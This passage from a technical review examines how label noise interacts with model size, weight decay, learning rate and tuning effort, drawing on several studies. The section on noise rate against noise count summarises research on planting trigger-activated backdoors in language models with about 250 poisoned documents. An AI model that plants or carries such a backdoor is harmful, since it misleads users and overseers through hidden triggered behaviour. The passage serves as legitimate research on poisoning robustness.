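clean ones, up to a constant. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore require 51/11 = 4.6 times as many correct labels, and the experiment required 5 times as many. This is one network on an easy dataset, but it suggests that the formula's general shape can hold outside the bounds.

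Rolnick and colleagues also observed that larger architectures tended to be more robust. On MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40% accuracy, while a four-layer convolutional network stayed at 91%. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four and six layers. The networks in these comparisons differ in type as well as size, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

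To get enough noisy examples, Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images many times, once with the correct label and otherwise with random ones. A network gives identical copies of an image the same answer, so it cannot fit their contradictory labels and therefore cannot interpolate the training data. A check on a small part of MNIST found essentially the same accuracy with new images as with reused ones, but only for one network. A finding that large networks cope well with correct labels diluted by random ones may therefore not carry over to networks that have memorized every wrong label.

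Accuracy under label noise also improved as the batch size rose from 32 to 256 for a small convolutional network on MNIST. Rolnick and colleagues explain that random labels within a batch pull the weights in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel, while the effects of correct labels add up. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the noisy labels with their expected effect on the loss, accuracy no longer fell as noise increased.

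The best learning rate fell as noise rose. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 1 was best on clean labels but unstable on noisy ones. Using the best clean-label learning rate at every noise level would therefore exaggerate the harm from noise. It would also bias a comparison of model sizes if some sizes tolerate a high learning rate better than others.

### Exchanging noisy rows for clean ones

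In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a pretrained model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named answers, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They measured its accuracy after training on different amounts of clean data, then used those results to find how many clean rows would match the accuracy of each noisy run.

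| Rows used | Noise | Points of accuracy lost | Equivalent clean rows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | 20% symmetric | 3.4 | 1,098 | 0.39 |
| 1,413 | 20% symmetric | 5.6 | 481 | 0.34 |
| 2,818 | 20% towards one similar answer | 7.4 | 455 | 0.16 |

The ratio of 0.39 does not test the formula, although it is close to the theoretical 0.36, because many of the questions had more than two possible answers and each noisy result comes from a single run. The accuracy used to calculate the ratio has a 95% interval of 81.1% to 85.6%, which corresponds on the clean curve to anything from fewer than 859 rows to more than 1,456.

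In the two symmetric runs, the smaller training set had 275 wrong labels and the larger one 548, yet the model trained on the smaller set lost more accuracy. This suggests that the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to harm when the number of correct labels changes too. The comparison is only suggestive, because Khan and Misri trained for four epochs in both runs, so the model trained on the smaller set also got half as many weight updates.

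In a comparison of model sizes, a difference in the amount of training data can look like a difference in robustness. If a laboratory trained a small model on the 1,413 rows and a large one on all 2,818, the large model might appear to lose 2 points less from the same noise rate even if the two were equally robust.

Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier, which counts words and short strings of characters, on the same corrupted labels. On clean labels it was only a point behind Laya, but at 40% symmetric noise it lost 19.5 points, while Laya lost 8.7. Laya is much larger, but it is also pretrained and has a different design, so the gap cannot be attributed to size.

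### Parameters per example

The same network can be heavily overparameterized on one dataset and barely so on another. A network with a million parameters has 200 parameters per example when trained on 5,000 examples, but only 20 when trained on 50,000. By the usual intuition for double descent, this ratio matters because a network with spare parameters may fit the wrong labels without much harm to its other predictions.

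Wen and colleagues call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop as the network fits more of its training data. They found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs interpolated the training set benignly. Overfitting was not benign for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and its test loss rose as it fitted more of the training set. They estimated that the ResNets have about 10 million parameters and ImageNet has about a million images, which gives about ten parameters per image. The same number of parameters would give about 200 per image on CIFAR-10.

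Their explanation combines this ratio with label noise, since ImageNet contains many wrong or ambiguous labels. They analysed a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, and let the number of parameters N grow in proportion to the number of examples n, which they call mild overparameterization. In this setting, they proved three results:

- With correct labels, the error of the fully trained classifier approaches zero as n grows.
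- With a fixed noise rate p, its error stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.
- With noisy labels and a small enough learning rate, some stopping point within the first epoch gives an error that again approaches zero.

The constant in the second result is

the smaller of 2.3% and e^(−u)/u, where u = cN/(pn)

and c is an unknown constant. Since pn is the number of wrong labels, this bound depends on the number of parameters per wrong label. Doubling the noise rate affects it exactly as halving the parameters would. Earlier theory had found benign overfitting with noisy labels when N grows much faster than n, so the ratio decides between the two outcomes.

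Wen and colleagues then tested both factors on CIFAR-10. They flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. Validation accuracy rose and then fell, and it fell more sharply when there was more noise. Noise alone was therefore enough to make overfitting harmful, even with far more parameters per image than on ImageNet.

In the width experiment, with 20% noise, accuracy at the end of training rose with width, most steeply among the narrower networks, but accuracy at the best epoch hardly changed. Width therefore gave almost no benefit in this study unless training continued past the best epoch.

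This result could reflect model size or the ratio of model size to data. The experiment does not separate these explanations because every network trained on the same 50,000 images, so a sixteenfold increase in parameters was also a sixteenfold increase in parameters per image. The original contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet does not separate them either, because the two runs also differed in architecture, number of classes, training length, learning rate schedule and weight decay.

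The theory supports the ratio, but it may not apply to ResNets. In the linear model, each additional parameter is an additional input feature, whereas widening a ResNet adds parameters without changing the input images. Wen and colleagues say they do not know how the two kinds of parameter count correspond. The result is also only a lower bound on the error, so it does not show how fast the actual error falls as N rises.

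They varied N and n separately only in simulations of the linear model, each from 16 to 512. They interpret even those simulations inconsistently, reporting in the main text that overfitting consistently happened under noise, but in the appendix that it became benign with enough parameters per example.

Training under four conditions would distinguish between the two explanations. The table gives the number of parameters per image in each condition, relative to the narrow network on the small dataset, assuming the wide network has 16 times as many parameters as the narrow one.

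| | 3,125 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 1 | 1/16 |
| Wide network | 16 | 1 |

If only the ratio of network size to dataset size matters, noise should harm the narrow network on 3,125 images as much as the wide network on 50,000. Noise should harm each network equally on both datasets if only network size matters. Each of the four combinations of network and dataset needs its own clean-label control, because accuracy depends strongly on the amount of data even without noise. The experimenter also has to decide whether to match epochs or weight updates, since at the same batch size, an epoch on the larger dataset has 16 times as many updates.

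The result will most likely be mixed. The amount of data clearly matters for a model of fixed size. Near the interpolation threshold, adding examples can even raise test error, as an earlier section described. The final ascent that Xue and colleagues reported also depends on the number of examples, as the next section discusses.

### Noise rate against noise count

Some research has found that the number of bad examples matters but their share of the training data hardly does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a few poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

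The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate needed fell by a factor of about 20 while the number of documents needed stayed roughly constant.

In those runs, the amount of text grew in proportion to model size. The extra text could have weakened the backdoor by diluting the poisoned examples, while larger models' faster learning strengthened it, and the two effects might have cancelled. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half as much and twice as much text, and found similar results. When they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

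The evidence for a near-constant count is good but coarse. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could more than double across the range of sizes undetected. That would still be a small change compared with a twentyfold increase in data.

This finding should not be applied to random label noise. The poisoned documents all pair the trigger with the same behaviour, and clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text provides almost no counterexamples. Randomly mislabelled cats have inconsistent labels and resemble correctly labelled cats, so each additional correct label weakens their influence. Souly and colleagues also measured a different outcome, behaviour after the trigger, and a backdoored model can perform normally on everything else.

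Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a case closer to label noise. They corrupted a fraction ε of a language model's training tokens without any particular target, and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text (perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well). Each corrupted run had a clean control with the same architecture, amount of training and schedule. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed

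rise = C × ε^a,

where a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training, and at the point in training where Halder and colleagues compared sizes, both increased with model size.

If both constants increase with model size, the ranking of sizes can depend on the noise rate. For example, a small model might have C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large one C = 2 and a = 1.2 (invented values).

| Corrupted fraction | Rise, small model | Rise, large model |
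|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 38% | 47% |

The large model is more robust than the small one at noise rates below about 18% and less robust above that, so a study at 5% noise and a study at 30% would reach opposite conclusions. Researchers should therefore test several noise rates before making a general claim about model size.

The fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth model would give an exponent of 2. Corrupting a small fraction ε of the data moves the model's best weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean error is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, or ε².

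To get other exponents, Halder and colleagues analysed a linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, and training limits the influence of any single example. Raising the limit preserves more of this information but lets corrupted examples do more damage. With the best limit at each noise rate, the exponent depends on a number q, which is larger when extreme examples are rarer:

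- a = q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters per example stays fixed as the noise becomes small
- a = 2 − 2/q if data first becomes plentiful relative to parameters, and the noise then becomes small

For q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Halving the noise would cut the harm by 37% in the first case and by 65% in the second. In this model, the number of parameters per example therefore determines both how large the harm is and how quickly it grows with the noise rate. Simulations of the linear model agreed with both exponents. The link to real language models is weaker, and Halder and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

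### Which labels are wrong

Two papers can both report 20% noise on the same dataset even though their models trained on different numbers of wrong labels. Redrawing 20% of the labels at random from ten classes makes only 18% wrong, because some examples get their old label back. On CIFAR-10, that is 9,000 wrong labels, compared with 10,000 if every selected label changes.

Unbalanced classes widen the gap when an experimenter shuffles the selected labels among themselves. If one class makes up 70% of the data and three others make up 10% each, a shuffled label matches the original with probability

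0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52,

so shuffling 20% of the labels leaves only 9.6% wrong. Shuffling also preserves how common each class is, whereas replacing labels evenly with other classes makes the rare ones look more common.

Chance adds a smaller difference. Some experimenters corrupt each label independently with probability 20%, so the share actually corrupted varies. In Khan and Misri's full dataset, it was 19.4%. The standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points with 50,000 examples and 1.8 with 500. Corrupting an exact number of labels avoids this variation, and giving every model size the same corrupted labels removes another source of random differences.

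The program should also corrupt the labels once, before training. If it draws new wrong labels every epoch, the network has no fixed errors to memorize, and training for many epochs becomes more like a single pass.

Symmetric and asymmetric noise differ in severity even at the same realized rate. A useful measure for comparing them is the correct class's lead, meaning how much more often it appears as the label than the most common wrong class does. The table assumes ten classes and that asymmetric noise gives all the mislabeled examples in a class the same wrong label.

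| Noise rate | Lead, symmetric noise | Lead, asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.33 | −0.20 |

When asymmetric noise exceeds 50%, the wrong class is in the majority, so a larger network that learns the labels more accurately will make more mistakes on clean test examples. A size comparison at 40% asymmetric noise is therefore close to this limit, which symmetric noise reaches only at 90%.

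Khan and Misri's results fit this, since noise that changed labels to one similar answer did more than twice as much damage as symmetric noise at the same rate. They did not test errors concentrated on one unrelated answer, so their experiment does not show whether the extra damage came from concentrating the errors or from choosing a similar answer.

Rolnick and colleagues had found much less difference. They diluted MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each correct one and gradually skewed the noise towards certain classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong class was almost as frequent as the correct one. Skewing the errors towards easily confused classes was slightly less harmful than skewing them towards random classes. But the study spread the errors over all the wrong classes in a graded way, which is milder than sending every error to one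 class.

The harm from label noise also depends on which images carry the wrong labels. When Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Randomly labelled images of static did no appreciable harm. A web dataset whose errors are mostly irrelevant pictures may therefore be easier to learn from than its noise rate suggests.

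Naturally occurring label errors usually depend on the individual example. An annotator is more likely to mislabel a blurred cat than a clear one, so the average error rate can be far lower than the rate on difficult examples. If 2% of labels are wrong on the easy nine-tenths of a dataset and 50% on the difficult tenth, the overall rate is 6.8%.

Simulated noise probably understates this difficulty. Khan and Misri cite NoiseBench, a benchmark for finding names in text, where real annotation errors were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones. In their own data, a second language model disagreed with the original label on 33 multiple-choice items. On 16 of these, it chose the similar answer that their asymmetric noise would have used, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The figure of 16 depends on how they identify the similar answer, and the labels all came from language models,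 so it is only weak evidence about human errors.

The effect of model size could differ between natural and random noise. A larger network might learn annotators' habitual mistakes faster, such as labelling huskies in snow as wolves, and more data would reinforce those mistakes. Experiments with random labels cannot detect this.

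## Learning rate, weight decay and tuning effort

Most comparisons of model sizes use the same learning rate and weight decay for every network, but settings that suit a narrow network may suit a wide one badly. Xue and colleagues also kept these settings fixed when they found that extra width can hurt under label noise, so the harm could come from the width or from the settings.

### Final ascent in a linear model

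Xue and colleagues gave the final ascent its name and explained it with a two-layer linear network. The first layer is random and stays fixed, so training chooses only the weights of the second layer. It does so by ridge regression, which minimizes

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights.

In this model, the ridge penalty λ acts as weight decay. The labels are numbers, and label noise adds a random amount with variance σ² to each one.

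The expected test loss has three parts, which respond differently to width:

- The squared bias, which is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many training sets, falls as the network gets wider.
- The variance that would exist even with clean labels rises and then falls.
- The variance due to label noise keeps rising.

The third part is proportional to the noise-to-sample ratio κ = σ²/(n/d), where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. When κ is small, the other two parts dominate, and wide networks do best. When κ is large enough, the third part eventually outweighs the other two, which fall as width grows, and the lowest loss occurs at an intermediate width. Doubling n halves κ, as does halving σ².

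These formulas assume that n is much larger than d. Xue and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 input dimensions and found a final ascent with 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples. Below about 100 examples, adding data could create a final ascent where there had been none, but above that it made the ascent milder.

They also found that a stronger ridge penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced. This is mainly because the penalty lowers the loss at intermediate widths, where the ascent begins, rather than because it harms wide networks.

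### Final ascent in deep networks

Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ResNet34s of different widths. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training data and loss | Label noise | Weight decay | Final ascent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth, squared error, 1,000 epochs | 20% symmetric | 0.0005 | No, double descent |
| One fifth, squared error, 1,000 epochs | 20% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
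| One fifth, cross-entropy, 500 epochs | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |
| One twentieth, cross-entropy, 500 epochs | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| All, cross-entropy, 500 epochs | 40% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| All, cross-entropy, 500 epochs | 30% asymmetric | 0.0005 | Yes |
| All, robust method (ELR), 120 epochs | 40% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |

Within each experiment, all widths used the same training recipe. In the first two rows, for example, the learning rate started at 0.1 for every network and dropped by a factor of 10 every 400 epochs.

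Much of the conflict with Wen and colleagues disappears in the first row, since they also used 20% noise and a weight decay of 0.0005. Both groups found that the widest networks improved under those conditions, although Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and Xue and colleagues mainly measured test loss. Xue and colleagues saw the final ascent at 20% noise when they doubled the weight decay.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the second and third rows. Both experiments used a fifth of the data and a weight decay of 0.001, yet the final ascent appeared at 20% noise and not at 60%. They differed in loss function, number of epochs and learning rate schedule, so at least one of these seems to have a large effect. The noise rate at which the final ascent begins therefore applies only to a particular training recipe.

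The final ascent returned at 60% noise with a smaller training set, as the linear theory predicts. But Xue and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so the networks trained on a twentieth of the data also got only about a quarter as many weight updates as those trained on a fifth. The experiment does not separate the effect of less data from the effect of fewer updates.

The comparison between symmetric and asymmetric noise has a similar problem. The asymmetric noise affected only five of the ten classes, turning trucks into automobiles, birds into aeroplanes, deer into horses, and cats and dogs into each other. Xue and colleagues define the noise level as the fraction of the whole training set that is mislabelled. Taken literally, 30% noise would mean that 60% of the labels in those five classes are wrong. Above 50%, learning the labels more accurately increases clean test error. If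 the 30% applies within each affected class, 15% of the whole set is mislabelled. On either reading, the two kinds of noise differ in severity as well as in pattern. The difference between them was not obvious on CIFAR-100, where each wrong label came from the same group of five similar classes as the correct one.

The last row of the table uses early-learning regularization (ELR), which makes wrong labels harder to memorize by penalizing a network when its predictions drift from a running average of its earlier ones. Xue and colleagues also saw a final ascent with DivideMix, which discards labels that are probably wrong and keeps training on the images without them. They suggest that such methods act like very strong regularization and lower the loss most at intermediate widths. This is plausible, but the ELR runs also used a much lower initial learning rate and fewer epochs than the ordinary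 runs, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect.

The pattern extends beyond ResNets. Vision transformers showed a final ascent on CIFAR-10, and more data made it milder. On photographs of cars with naturally occurring label errors from web searches, a large convolutional network had its lowest test loss at an intermediate density, with some of its weights fixed at zero. Many of the web images were no longer available or would not open, so the nominal noise rates of 40% and 80% fell to 29% and 71%.

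Xue and colleagues also used the weights of small networks to calculate an upper bound on how sharply their outputs could change with their inputs. The bound fell with width on clean labels but rose with width at 40% noise. This fits the idea that wide networks learn smoother functions from clean labels and more jagged ones from noisy labels. Again, all widths used the same training recipe, so the measurement does not show whether more regularization would have kept the wide networks smooth.

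### Tuning the penalty for each size

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that when each model size gets its own best ridge penalty, expected test error never rises as the model grows, whatever the amount of label noise. The result applies to Gaussian inputs with independent dimensions, where a model of size m receives only m random projections of the input.

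The best penalty in this model falls with size. To a small model, the part of the signal it cannot see looks like additional noise. If the input has d dimensions and the total strength of the signal is S, the noise variance such a model faces is

σ² + (1 − m/d)S.

The paper's formula for the best penalty depends on model size, although the paper describes the best penalty as constant across sizes. With σ² = 0.25 and S = 1, the formula gives 1 for a model that uses a quarter of the dimensions and 0.25 for one that uses them all, so the smaller model needs a stronger penalty.

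*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to a much broader class of random-feature models, which are shallow networks that train only their last layer. With the best penalty at each width, adding features lowers the expected test error even with noisy labels. The derivation assumes that the features behave statistically like Gaussian variables, but its predictions closely matched experiments on real data.

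Simon and colleagues write the penalty as δ times the number of features, so holding δ fixed strengthens the total penalty as the network widens. Xue and colleagues instead hold the total penalty fixed. "The same regularization at every width" could therefore mean a fixed δ in one paper and a fixed total penalty in another.

A simple case shows why the penalty may need to grow. Suppose a model makes its prediction from k nearly identical features whose weights add up to w. Sharing w equally gives each feature a weight of w/k, so the penalty is

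λ × k × (w/k)² = λw²/k.

With ten times as many features, the model can make the same prediction with a tenth of the penalty, so λ must grow in proportion to k to keep the penalty on that prediction constant.

These guarantees apply to model size and don't necessarily extend to other things an experimenter might vary, such as sample size. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case in which adding a second training example raises the expected error, even with the best penalty for each sample size. The noise is concentrated on one kind of input, so a single penalty has to serve both clean and very noisy data. Natural label errors are often uneven in this way too.

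### Fixed and scaled penalties in the same model

Xue and colleagues cite the work on optimal regularization but treat the double descent peak and the final ascent as separate phenomena. In their formulas, the penalty affects both. The calculation below is new but uses only those formulas.

Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions, and let λ₀ be the ridge penalty divided by n/d. Let s be an eigenvalue of WᵀW, where W holds the weights of the random first layer. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the first layer passes on one direction of the input. The trained model recovers a fraction

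b = s/(s + λ₀)

of the signal in that direction, and the expected test loss is

average over s of [(1 − b)² + κb²].

The first term is the loss from signal the model fails to fit, and the second is the loss from noise it fits. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 1/(1 + κ) and a loss of κ/(1 + κ), the lowest possible with any penalty or width.

As the network widens, the eigenvalues cluster around γ. If λ₀ stays fixed, b approaches 1, the model fits all the noise, and the loss approaches κ. If λ₀ = κγ, b approaches 1/(1 + κ) and the loss approaches the lowest possible value. For κ = 0.5, the loss approaches 0.5 in the first case and 0.333 in the second.

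| γ | Fixed λ₀ = 1 | Fixed λ₀ = 4 | Scaled, λ₀ = κγ | Best λ₀ at each width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.571 | 0.396 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.417 | 0.358 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.343 |
| 32 | 0.470 | 0.406 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Only the two columns with a fixed penalty show a final ascent. An experimenter who doubled γ from 4 to 8 would conclude that width hurts when λ₀ = 1 and helps when λ₀ = 4. The scaled penalty is slightly too strong at finite widths, since the best values of λ₀ are about 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 15.5, but the difference soon becomes negligible.

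In the table, raising λ₀ from 1 to 4 lowers the widest network's loss from 0.470 to 0.406. Stronger regularization still makes the final ascent more pronounced because it also lowers the loss at the best intermediate width, while the loss curves for both values of λ₀ eventually climb to 0.5.

In this model, holding the penalty fixed causes the final ascent. The calculation establishes this only for the linear case.

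How much noise hurts also depends on the penalty used for the clean-label control. The next table gives the rise in test loss from clean to noisy labels, again for κ = 0.5.

| γ | λ₀ = 1 for noisy and clean labels | λ₀ = κγ for noisy and clean labels | Best λ₀ for each, chosen separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.205 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| 32 | 0.469 | 0.220 | 0.336 |

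Noise harms wider networks more in the first two columns and less in the third. The size-by-noise interaction changes sign because the best penalty for clean labels is close to zero, and the control trained with that penalty makes no errors at any of these widths. Reusing the noisy run's penalty increases the control's error, especially for the narrow network.

Using the same penalty for noisy and clean labels measures how much noise harms one fixed procedure, while tuning the penalty separately for each measures how much accuracy a practitioner loses to noise even with the best tuning. Both are reasonable to measure, but a paper should say which it measured. "Tuned per size" is not enough, because it doesn't specify whether the penalty was also tuned separately for noisy and clean labels.

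### Whether tuning removes the final ascent in deep networks

Weight decay in a ResNet may not regularize the way a ridge penalty does. ResNets normally rescale the outputs of their convolutional layers to a standard range, so multiplying all the weights of such a layer by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged. Shrinking those weights therefore does not by itself simplify the learned function, but it does make each update larger relative to the weights, much like raising the learning rate.

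Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 for a million updates, with several strengths of weight decay. With little or no weight decay, test error showed double descent. When they took the best strength at each width, the error fell almost steadily as width increased. No single strength was best for every width. They chose a setting that shows double descent without added noise, so the experiment does not test label noise directly.

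*Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, removed the double-descent peak in five-layer convolutional networks, including at 20% label noise. But the clean and noisy experiments used different optimizers, so they do not show whether noise changes how much dropout helps each width. A method that removes the peak may still leave a final ascent, a rise in test error at larger widths.

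Liu and Lu came closer to the experiment that is needed by training networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units on noisy modular arithmetic at several strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to wider networks. Beyond the threshold, test accuracy did not fall as width increased, so they saw no final ascent in test error. A study with strong weight decay and a narrower range of widths might not have included networks wide enough to show the second descent.

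Liu and Lu's results form a separate curve for each regularization strength, whereas tuning per size means taking the best point at each width. They also changed the activation function, which turns a hidden unit's input into its output. With quadratic and GeLU activations, the benefit of width levelled off within the tested range. In a variant that shared its first-layer weights between the two input numbers, the network could not fit all the wrong labels at any width, and test accuracy did not vary steadily with size. Liu and Lu suggest that in this case choosing the right regularization may help more than enlarging the network.

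The choice of regularizer matters as well as its strength. In a ResNet34 trained with 50% noise, Xue and colleagues found that the best density gave a lower test loss than the best weight decay. A wide network with perfectly tuned weight decay may therefore still do worse than it could with another regularizer.

The two published strengths of weight decay, 0.0005 and 0.001, are too few to show whether tuning removes the final ascent. An experimenter could test this by repeating the runs on a fifth of CIFAR-10 at 20% noise with many more strengths, extending the range at each width until the loss gets worse on both sides of the best strength. If the loss at the best strength still rises for the widest networks, fixed weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

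### Weight decay and the size of language models

The clearest measurements of how the best weight decay changes with model size come from language models trained on ordinary text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens, repeating the data as often as was useful.

They began with a weight decay of 0.1, a common default, and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model ended with a higher validation loss than the 600-million one. When they tuned weight decay as well, loss fell steadily with size. These were the best settings they found:

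| | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate × weight decay | 0.0024 | 0.0048 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |

The last row is the peak learning rate times the weight decay, which is the fraction by which weight decay shrinks each weight per update at that learning rate. The weight-decay setting quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but the shrinkage per update grows by only a third because the larger model uses a lower learning rate. Weight decays from two papers are therefore hard to compare without their learning rates.

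Kim and colleagues also checked whether tuning one size would have been enough. They used the smallest model's best weight decay, 0.8, at every size, while still tuning the learning rate and number of epochs. Loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. When they instead reused the smallest model's 16 epochs and tuned the other settings, the benefit of size leveled off much sooner.

The best weight decay fell when the models had more unique data. When data grew in proportion to parameters, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs stayed near 16. This suggests the larger models needed stronger weight decay because they had more parameters per token. A fixed weight decay might also put large networks at a disadvantage in image experiments where every network trains on the same dataset.

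The search was careful but probably not perfectly even across model sizes. Kim and colleagues limited the learning rate to 0.003, and the two smallest models worked best at that limit. If a higher rate would have helped those two models, the reported benefit of size is slightly too large. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24, so the models differed in shape as well as size. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difference in shape but doubt it was a serious problem, because tuning the weight decay restored the largest model's advantage.

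None of these experiments added wrong labels. They show that a fixed weight decay can make large models look worse when data is limited, but not how the best value changes with the noise rate.

With strong weight decay, loss fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end of training, so the setting that finished best was behind for much of the run. An experimenter who rejects settings based on short trial runs could therefore discard the best weight decay, and this would happen most often for the model sizes that need strong regularization.

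### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A rough calculation shows why a wide network may need a lower learning rate. Suppose a hidden unit receives m inputs, each about 1 in size. The optimizer Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, almost regardless of how large the gradient is. The changes often push the unit's total input in the same direction, so that input can move by up to

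m × η.

With η = 0.001, the learning rate times the number of inputs is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 1.6 for 1,600. A learning rate that makes small adjustments in the narrow network could therefore make training unstable in the wide one. Dividing the wide network's learning rate by 16 would make the two values equal.

Some parameterizations, which are rules for how each layer's initial weights and learning rate depend on width, include this adjustment. The best known is the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which is designed to keep the change in each layer's outputs about the same at every width. An experimenter can then tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it for a wide one, which saves a lot of compute.

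μP makes the learning rate less likely to favour one width, but it does not make a comparison fair in every respect. Networks with equally large updates can still memorize wrong labels at different speeds. The best learning rate on clean labels may also be wrong for noisy ones, as Rolnick and colleagues found for a single network. And the theory concerns very wide networks trained in the same way, so checking a few learning rates at the largest width is safer than assuming that the best one transferred.

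Lowering the learning rate also weakens weight decay. With Adam, μP makes the hidden layers' learning rate inversely proportional to width. Kim and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that multiplies weight decay by the learning rate. Making the network 16 times wider therefore cuts the shrinkage per step in those layers to a sixteenth, unless the experimenter raises the weight decay 16-fold. If the weight decay stays fixed, wide networks get less regularization, and in the linear model too little regularization at large widths produces the final ascent. Raising weight decay in proportion to width is a sensible starting point for a search, but the best value may differ.

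The best learning rate also depends on training length. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of models that classify particle jets in high-energy physics, trained a model of about 6.7 million parameters on 40 million, 400 million and 40 billion tokens. As training got longer, the best learning rate fell at a given batch size, and the best batch size grew at a given learning rate. A comparison that trains large networks for fewer steps to equalize compute may therefore put them at a disadvantage if it reuses the learning rate from the longer runs.

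Choices about learning rate and tuning can change a field's conclusions. According to the physics study, early work on language models concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while later work put the power at 0.5. With a hundred times as much compute, the best model would be 29 times as large under the first rule and 10 times as large under the second. Researchers have traced the gap to learning rate schedules of unsuitable length, uneven tuning and differences in how the studies counted parameters.

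### Equal tuning budgets

Giving every size the same number of tuning runs seems like an obvious solution, but it can still favour one of them. Suppose an experimenter picks settings at random from a fixed range and wants at least one good combination. If a fraction f of the range is good, the chance of success in T trials is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the search range works well for a small network but only 5% for a large one. Ten random trials would then find a good setting with probability 89% for the small network and 40% for the large one, which would need about 45 trials to reach 90%. With ten trials each, the experimenter would often compare a well-tuned small network with a poorly tuned large one and attribute the difference to size.

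The search range can cause the same bias. Researchers often choose it based on experience with small networks, because those are quick to train. If the best learning rate for the large network lies outside the range, more trials won't find it. When the best value found is at the edge of the range, as with the learning rates of Kim and colleagues' two smallest models, this suggests that the search should continue past that edge.

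Matching the compute used for tuning favors the small network. If one run of the large network takes 16 times as many operations as a run of the small one, the compute for ten large runs is enough for 160 small ones, so the small network will come much closer to its best. Matching compute suits someone with a fixed amount of compute for the whole project, including tuning, but it is a poor way to find out how well each size can do.

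For that purpose, it seems better to give every size the same rule for when to stop searching. Kim and colleagues started from a good guess and tried moving each setting up or down by one step. If any change lowered the loss, they switched to the better combination and repeated the process until no single change helped. With three settings, each round takes at most six new runs. The method can miss a better combination that requires changing two settings at once, or stop early if random variation hides a small improvement. Kim and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss between repeated runs of their 300-million-parameter model, so differences much smaller than that should not decide the search.

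Label noise adds to the tuning effort because the best settings may differ between the noisy runs and the clean controls. A full grid of five weight decays, four learning rates and three training lengths has 60 combinations, or 480 runs across four model sizes and two noise conditions, before any repeats. Starting each search from the best settings of the neighbouring size would avoid many of these runs, provided the search can still move away from that starting point.

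A paper can show uneven tuning by reporting, for each model size, the best validation result after each number of trials. If the small network stopped improving after five trials and the large one was still improving at the twentieth, the large network's result probably underestimates what it could achieve with more tuning. The final accuracy should be measured on separate test data, for the same reason as when choosing a stopping epoch.

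## Comparing language models that were already pretrained

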